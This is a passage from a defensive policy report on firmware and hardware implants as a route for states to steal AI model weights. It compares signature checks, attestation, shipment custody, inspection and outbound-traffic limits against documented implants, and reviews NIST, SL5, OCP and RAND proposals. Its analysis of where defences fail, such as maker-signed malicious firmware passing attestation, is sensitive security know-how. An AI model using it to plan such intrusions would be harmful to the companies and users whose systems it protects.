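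Signed firmware adds another deterrent, because an attacker whose implant is discovered could lose a rare way past the signature check. Banerjee and Aarne note that states have a limited supply of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, and may not want to use them on less important targets. They also mention the diplomatic damage of getting caught. These concerns would discourage routine attacks more than an attack on a top-priority target.

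### When would a state use firmware anyway?

The usual reply is that better software defences will push attackers to target firmware. If a company removes weak passwords, watches its staff closely and encrypts the weights until they reach the GPU, a thief who controls the server can no longer easily read them. The GPU's own firmware, which the MOLE attack used, then becomes a more attractive target.

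The historical evidence for this reply is mixed. On Cisco firewalls with Secure Boot, attackers did not modify the start-up firmware and kept their malware in the operating system. Strong firmware checks can therefore push attackers into software. Whether attackers move down to firmware or up to software depends on which layer's security has improved more.

Software is probably still easier to attack than firmware in most clusters. SecurityWeek quoted RAND's 2024 conclusion that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible". RAND also expected the necessary improvements to take about five years. If a state can get in through software, it has little reason to use a valuable firmware tool for a single theft.

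RAND's analysis also supports the firmware route in one respect. The total cost of developing a capability can be misleading, because states build tools they can reuse, and one more attack may cost little. This applies well to GPUs, because one implant could work at several companies. Signed firmware makes the first success expensive, but an attacker could reuse a stolen signing key.

Interdiction avoids the problem of sequence because the attacker reaches the hardware before the owner does. It is realistic for AI servers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch illegal diversion to China, some of them hidden inside the servers. The trackers show that a government had gained access to AI hardware in transit, though they were not firmware implants.

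An attacker with physical access would still have to get malicious firmware past a signature check, and might prefer to add hardware instead. Smith and Ingram describe the Hermes attack, in which researchers recovered entire AI models by recording unencrypted traffic on the PCI Express connection to a GPU. This method requires no firmware changes. The NSA's catalogue also contains precedents for added hardware.

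A state that can influence the maker avoids more of the barriers, because the maker can sign any firmware. RAND's most direct precedent is Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. They weakened the machines and could read many governments' messages for decades, without depending on flaws in the customers' security. But a large public company that relies on factories and suppliers in several countries would be harder to control in secret than Crypto AG.

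A state that doesn't control an accelerator maker could break into it instead. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, uses the SolarWinds attack to show how much a breach of one supplier can expose. The victims included Microsoft, Cisco and several US government departments. About 18,000 customers installed the altered update, but the spies broke further into only about 100 companies and nine US agencies. A state that altered GPU firmware could be just as selective, though every customer would have a copy that an investigator might examine.

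### China's questions to NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide documents, but published no technical evidence with the summons.

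NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit them.

Senators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one design in which a chip answers messages from servers in known places, and its response time limits how far away it can be. This would reveal roughly where the chip was but, unlike a backdoor, would not let anyone read its data or switch it off. A remote shutdown feature would be much more serious, because an attacker who gained control of it could stop a whole cluster.

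The dispute continued after NVIDIA's denial. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software that would let customers monitor their GPUs, including their locations. The company again said that its hardware had no tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

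The Chinese allegation is not evidence of an implant, and both sides had an interest in the dispute, since China wanted its companies to use more Chinese chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep its customers. The dispute does show that a major government openly treated the maker's control over its chips as a risk. That concern is hard to settle because attestation cannot rule out a backdoor in the official firmware.

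Location checks could also give states a new reason to attack firmware on chips they already own. In Scher and Thiergart's design, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A government that wanted to hide its AI chips from foreign inspectors would have to defeat the chips' own protections. Stolen passwords or bribed employees would not help, because the government would already control the building and the servers. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

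### What security planners assume

RAND divides attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC). The categories are based on the resources behind a single operation, because the same state may put far more effort into one target than another.

| Category | Typical operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
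| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime group, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years | Up to $1 billion |

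The middle estimate for the Equation Group's module is 16 person-years, well within the 100 person-years of an OC4 operation. RAND thinks the most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. A GPU implant would take more work because it must defeat signed firmware, and no one has published a reliable estimate of how much more. It could still fit within an OC4 operation if the attacker already knew of a suitable flaw or had a suitable key. Otherwise, it might require an OC5 operation.

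In their draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's highest category, capable of an effort comparable to that of 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of published research. Their main example of a company that needs SL5 is one close to automating AI research entirely. They argue that a model's economic value would then come increasingly from the research it does inside the company, so other states would have strong reasons to steal the model or stop the work.

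Hardware attacks are a serious concern in both documents. RAND's list includes stealing the keys that makers use to sign firmware, tampering with equipment before delivery, compromising GPU hardware and physically breaking a chip's protections. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added to a chip during manufacturing could bypass all other security. They also want a hardware limit on the data leaving the part of a cluster that holds the weights, so that theft would take too long even if every other defence failed.

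Neither RAND nor the SL5 draft relies on the best-documented drive implants as evidence for these threats. RAND's examples of attacks through equipment include Operation Rubicon, SolarWinds, firmware flaws in Gigabyte products and alleged Chinese tampering with servers, but not the Equation Group's drive module or the NSA's ANT catalogue. RAND mentions compromised GPU hardware when it discusses deliberate attacks on the AI supply chain, but all its examples involve software. The SL5 draft's threat model cites no past implants. Smith and Ingram support their warning about malicious circuits in GPUs with academic research rather than a known attack.

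One of RAND's examples, a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, costs as little as $180. In 2008 the NSA's catalogue listed COTTONMOUTH-I, a USB plug with a similar purpose, at $20,300. The products differ, but the comparison suggests that a technique once confined to spy agencies can become cheap. GPU implants are less likely to become cheap while they depend on rare flaws or stolen keys.

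RAND based its assessment largely on interviews with 32 experts and on a wide range of past attacks. The experts agreed less about the abilities of the most capable attackers than about those of criminals and amateurs, and their opinions on supply-chain attacks varied widely. The SL5 draft took its description of the adversary from RAND, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused RAND's categories, so the three documents are not independent estimates of the threat.

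RAND also argues that the public record understates what states can do. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this claim, but it is consistent with how unlikely a carefully targeted implant is to be discovered. The claim is a good reason for an AI company to prepare for firmware attacks before anyone finds one in a GPU, but it doesn't establish whether the undisclosed attacks used firmware.

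## Which defences would have stopped the known implants, and do AI clusters have them?

Checking the firmware's signature every time the device starts would probably have stopped both the Equation Group's hard-drive implant and the iLOBleed implant in HP's servers. NVIDIA's H100 GPU and NVIDIA's secured network cards perform this check. The check does not stop malicious firmware that the manufacturer has signed, or hardware that a spy adds in transit. Defences against those attacks exist mostly as draft standards and designs.

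### Seven defences against four attacks

Three of the attacks in the table are based on documented cases: the Equation Group's remote rewriting of hard-drive firmware, the NSA's interception of servers, and iLOBleed, which ran in a server's BMC. The fourth is malicious firmware that carries the maker's genuine signature. Its closest precedent is the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which used ordinary software rather than firmware.

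"Stopped" means the implant could not have run or could not have done its job. "Detected" means the owner would have had evidence of it, and "missed" means neither. Each entry assumes that the defence works properly and is the only one the owner has.

| Defence | Drive rewritten remotely | Server intercepted in transit | Implant in a BMC | Malicious firmware signed by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
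| Signature check at every start | Stopped | Altered firmware stopped; added hardware missed | Stopped | Missed |
| Rollback protection | Missed | Missed, unless the attacker installs an old version | Stopped only if the attacker has to install an old version | Missed; can delay the clean-up |
| Attestation | Detected | Altered firmware detected; added hardware usually missed | Detected, if another computer checks the report | Missed |
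| Independent firmware review | Missed, but could expose the weakness beforehand | Missed | Missed, but could expose the flaw beforehand | Possibly detected |
| Custody of shipments | Missed | Stopped or detected | Missed | Missed |
| Inspection on arrival | Missed | Possibly detected | Missed, if the attack comes after delivery | Missed |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Missed; large thefts slowed | Internet contact stopped; radio contact missed | Sabotage missed; large thefts slowed | Missed; large thefts slowed |

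### Signature checks and old versions

A signature check would have stopped the drive implant only if the drive had verified all the code it loaded from the System Area at each start, beginning from code that the Equation Group could not rewrite. A check on the maker's update files would not have covered the group's changes, because the group wrote to the System Area with vendor-specific commands. Some sections of the System Area hold settings and logs that differ from drive to drive, so a maker cannot sign them in advance. A safe drive has to treat those sections as data and never run anything they contain.

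Rollback protection would not have helped on those drives. The drives accepted altered firmware directly, so the group didn't need to install an old version with a known flaw.

It is less clear whether these defences would have stopped iLOBleed, the BMC implant. Rollback protection stops an attacker from reinstalling old firmware on an updated controller, but it doesn't help an owner who never installed the update, and iLOBleed's victims may not have installed HPE's 2017 fix. An independent review may find a flaw before attackers do, but the owner still has to install the fix.

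Rollback protection can even hinder recovery from malicious firmware that comes from the maker. Suppose version 10 is clean, version 11 contains a backdoor, and a device refuses anything older than the newest version it has run. Once the device has run version 11, its owner cannot return to version 10. The maker has to release a clean version 12, and customers must trust that the attacker no longer has access to the process that produced version 11.

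### What attestation cannot show

A matching attestation report shows that a genuine device is running the maker's official firmware, but it is not evidence that the firmware is safe.

Comparing a GPU's firmware hash with the maker's published value would not detect code that a spy inside the company had added to the source. The maker would build and sign the altered firmware and publish its hash as the reference value, so every GPU that installed the release would report a matching hash.

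An outside laboratory could read the source code, build the firmware itself and publish the hash of the result. If that hash matches the one a device reports, the owner knows that the laboratory has examined the code the device is running. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. The laboratory could still overlook a backdoor, especially one that resembles an ordinary programming mistake.

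A maker working under government pressure might send a malicious version to just one customer. Attestation could expose this if every customer used the same public list of reference values, since the malicious version's hash would not be on it. If the customer instead fetched the reference values from the maker's own server, the server could supply the malicious version's hash, and the check would pass. If the values had to come from a public log that no one could alter unnoticed, the attacker would have to either leave the malicious version out, which would make the comparison fail, or list it where any researcher could ask what it was.

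Attestation can also miss attacks that happen after startup, because a device usually measures its firmware as it starts. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in genuine firmware without changing the measured files, the hashes stay the same.

### Shipments, inspection and hidden radios

Good custody of shipments keeps an attacker from having enough time alone with the equipment to alter it, or from altering it without leaving signs. Seals help, but NSA staff routinely opened and repackaged equipment, so a buyer whom a state might target cannot rely on an intact box as proof that nobody opened it. The buyer needs to know who had the shipment at every stage and to investigate any unexplained delay.

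Inspection on arrival can find tampering that custody controls missed. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a draft practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a method in which the maker records the components it put into each machine and the buyer compares that record with the machine that arrives. This method is better suited to finding a swapped part than an extra chip that never identifies itself to the computer. To find such a chip, an inspector may have to X-ray the board or compare it with a known good one.

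A company that buys thousands of servers may inspect only some of them. If a spy has altered one server in a shipment of 1,000 and the company inspects 50 at random, it has a 95 per cent chance of missing the altered one. If the spy has altered ten, the chance of missing them all is still about 60 per cent. Sampling therefore works poorly against the selective attacks that states seem to prefer.

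Limits on outbound traffic can make an implant useless, though they don't remove it. The "beacon" implants in the NSA's 2010 account contacted the agency over the internet. On a network with no outside connection, they would have had no effect, and their attempts to connect might have revealed them. IRONCHEF used a hidden radio instead, which no firewall would have blocked. iLOBleed erased disks, which an implant can do without sending data out.

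### What NIST's publications cover

In 2018 NIST published the final version of Regenscheid's SP 800-193, its general guidance on protecting device firmware. The guidelines aim to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and restore a genuine copy. The third aim addresses implants like iLOBleed, which faked its own removal, because a device infected this way needs to recover without relying on the infected code. But the guidelines let the maker decide which firmware is genuine, so a device can meet them in full and still run a malicious release.

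Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) wrote SP 800-234, a security guide for high-performance computing systems, the scientific supercomputers from which AI clusters developed. The guide is an overlay, a set of adjustments to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, that starts from the "moderate" set and adds guidance or discussion to 60 of its controls. It was released on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*.

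The public draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) contains little about firmware implants. It keeps the general control on firmware integrity, but adds only that the control covers system software and firmware, not programs that users install. Its 288 controls do not include NIST's specific controls for verifying the start-up process, protecting start-up firmware, and authenticating code before installation. It keeps several supply-chain controls, including inspection of components for tampering, but adds no supercomputer-specific guidance for them.

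Some of the draft's advice makes sense for performance but would leave room for an implant. It says that scanning one of many identical machines for known flaws may be enough. That is reasonable for a shared flaw, but scanning one machine could not reveal an implant in another. The draft also says that encrypting internal traffic may not be feasible, which would leave the traffic readable to an implant in a network card. It warns that long computing jobs can outlast the deadline for installing security fixes. A training run could likewise keep a cluster on vulnerable firmware, since GPU firmware updates need a restart.

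Firmware is more prominent in SP 800-239, a NIST draft published on 27 July 2026 and open for comment until 25 September. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) rank attacks on firmware "among the most significant threats" to AI data centres. They name the BMC, NIC, GPU and storage controllers among the parts at risk.

They discuss only the BMC and the motherboard's start-up firmware in detail. They note that an attacker could reach the start-up firmware by renting a whole server, much as Zaddach and colleagues had suggested for hard drives. For accelerators, they warn that monitoring is often insufficient and describe two other dangers, neither of which involves a firmware implant. One customer's data may remain in a GPU's memory when the next customer starts work, and an attacker may be able to flip bits in that memory and make a model less accurate.

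Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing. They describe a root of trust as effective against hardware and firmware attacks. That claim is too broad, because a root of trust that relies on the maker's signature would accept a malicious release from the maker. They also mention that some high-security data centres could limit how fast data enters and leaves.

The draft describes the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and warns that states may tamper with accelerators and network equipment. But it leaves supply-chain protection to a separate NIST project, so it does not cover custody of shipments or inspection on arrival. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack established standards.

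*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, identifies a related gap in existing standards. The systems that manage a cluster, including BMCs and the tools that distribute firmware, can let one break-in spread across all of it. The paper also points out that AI training moves huge volumes of data between machines inside the cluster, where the usual methods of inspecting traffic are less useful. An infected network card that sent data to another machine in the cluster might therefore go unnoticed until the data reached the point where traffic leaves the cluster.

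The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that the NIST draft is voluntary for the private sector but that earlier NIST publications later became conditions of government contracts. A company that wants to sell computing power to the US government may eventually have to follow the final version.

### What the SL5 draft adds

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the most demanding requirements, including the firmware controls missing from the NIST overlay's list. It requires accelerators to verify their start-up process from a hardware root of trust and accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even when an attacker fully controls the server. Accelerators must also be able to prove to each other what firmware they are running before they exchange data, without relying on the server.

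The draft's rule on code authentication covers firmware and every other program that runs on an accelerator in a "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network that holds the model weights. The rule is meant to stop an attacker who controls the server from sending the GPU a program that copies the weights. An attacker could still move the weights out gradually by running approved programs in a certain order, so Thiergart and colleagues also want either the firmware to enforce an approved sequence or the company to combine operations into larger programs that it has checked.

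To secure the supply chain, companies would keep an inventory of suppliers and extend their security requirements to their suppliers' own suppliers. Before first use, they would examine critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that each rejects unsigned firmware and produces valid attestation reports. Sampling works here because a design fault would appear in every chip. But these tests cannot show whether the firmware the manufacturer signs is safe.

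Thiergart and colleagues suggest custom development of critical components when the risk from a supplier is unacceptable. For GPUs, this conflicts with their rule that accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, because a company that distrusted the official firmware could not install its own without the manufacturer's help. On NVIDIA's network cards, however, customers can replace the public keys and sign the firmware themselves.

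The draft's last line of defence is its hardware limit on data leaving the weight enclave. The authors have not yet settled on a figure, but the size of the model sets the scale. To make the theft of one terabyte take a year, the limit would have to be about 254 kilobits per second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second

That is enough for about 5,000 words of plain English a second, or ten words a second for each of roughly 500 people. A laboratory that uses its model for internal research might accept this limit, but a chat service with millions of users could not. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the results it must send out. They suggest reducing the outward traffic, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The limit would not protect something as small as an encryption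 key, which an attacker could send out almost at once.

The implant must also be unable to tamper with the device that enforces the limit. If the server's own network card counted the outgoing data, an implant in that card could falsify the count.

Radio links would bypass the limit, so the draft bans wireless devices from secure areas and requires those areas to be shielded. Racks that hold the weights must weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Such shielding would probably have made the hidden radios in the NSA's catalogue useless.

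### The Open Compute Project

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware, has two projects that address weaknesses in the defences above. One of them, a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E., began in 2023. A device maker gives its firmware to an approved outside laboratory, which examines it and publishes a short report with the hash of the version it reviewed. An owner can compare that hash with the one in a device's attestation report. Of the seven defences, only this kind of review offers a direct chance of catching a backdoor in signed firmware.

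The protection depends on how many components and versions the laboratories review. Each report applies to one version, and the maker may release another a few weeks later. One AI server can have more than 20 pieces of firmware, each with its own versions, from several companies, so a review of one drive or network card leaves most of the server unexamined. Customers also learn much less from the published summary than the laboratory learned from its review.

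Caliptra, the other project, is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and other devices. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. Because the design is public, outside researchers can look for mistakes in the code that all later checks depend on. They cannot do this for the H100, because NVIDIA keeps the code of its own security processor secret.

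AMD and NVIDIA are involved in Caliptra, so accelerators could plausibly adopt it, but their support is not evidence that a particular product contains it. The H100 uses NVIDIA's own root of trust, and NVIDIA's documents for the ConnectX-7 describe a hardware root of trust without identifying it as Caliptra. Even when a maker announces that a chip includes Caliptra, a buyer cannot easily confirm that the circuits match the published design. Caliptra also measures firmware without determining whether it is safe, so it must be combined with something like the review programme.

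### RAND's design for a sealed-off data centre

Another approach is to assume that some component may be malicious and design the building so that the component can do little harm. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes this for facilities that run trained models (inference). The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. An implant behind an inward-facing diode could receive commands but not send anything back through it.

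A working service still has to send out answers, and an implant could try to hide stolen data in them. RAND therefore adds formally verified protocols between the separated parts, meaning protocols that have been mathematically proved to behave as specified. It also calls for purpose-built components with as few features as possible, which leaves less firmware for an attacker to alter and for a reviewer to read. However, a proof about a design doesn't guarantee that the factory built the device to that design.

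RAND claims that companies or governments could build such a data centre today with proven technologies. The SL5 draft finds that current accelerators lack some of the protections it calls for, but the two claims can both be true if the diodes and partitions confine an accelerator that nobody fully trusts. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so its claim is about the available parts, not a tested facility.

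The design requires fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these restrictions limit its wider use. The design would not protect a model during training, when engineers need to change the software often.

### What AI clusters have now

Many AI data centres already have the hardware for some of these defences. The table separates that hardware from proposals and from what an outsider has no good way to check.

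| Defence | Available in current products or practice | Specified or proposed | Hard to verify from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks | H100 GPUs and secured ConnectX-7 cards check firmware at start-up | Checks on all code that an accelerator runs | Whether the checking code has a flaw |
| Rollback protection | Forbidden-version lists on secured ConnectX-7 cards; some protection on the H100 | Minimum versions on every device | How strictly the H100 refuses old versions |
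| Attestation | Signed reports from both devices | Continuous checking, with records that reveal tampering | Whether a company requests the reports and acts on mismatches |
| Independent review | OCP's programme | Routine review of every device's firmware | What the laboratories told the makers |
| Custody and inspection | Buyers' and makers' own procedures | X-rays, electrical tests and supplier controls | Which AI companies do this, and how thoroughly |
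| Limits on outbound traffic | Firewalls and monitoring | Hardware limits and data diodes | The limits that companies actually enforce |

In practice, the largest gap may be between having a security feature and using it. GPUs that can produce attestation reports make a cluster no safer if nobody requests the reports. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous checking for this reason, but no public register lists which AI companies do it.

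Newer hardware still has gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell generation relies on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate the GPU's memory and verify code. They want the accelerator itself to control both, so that an attacker who breaks into the main processor still cannot read the weights. Their criticism is compatible with NVIDIA's statement that the GPU runs only firmware NVIDIA has signed, because it probably concerns the programs that customers send to the GPU, which fall under the draft's wider rule on code authentication.

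They also found that current accelerators cannot stop an attacker from combining approved operations to steal data. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by removing the accelerator's need to trust the main processor. Turning such ideas into products takes years, because makers have to include security features before they finalise a chip's design. The SL5 standard is meant to be achievable for AI companies by 2028 or 2029, and it lists the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question.

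*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the purchase of their components from China. It also proposes that federal contracts require AI data centres to report security incidents. This would make it harder for a company to keep secret an implant it had found in a GPU or network card, though it would not reveal implants the company had missed.
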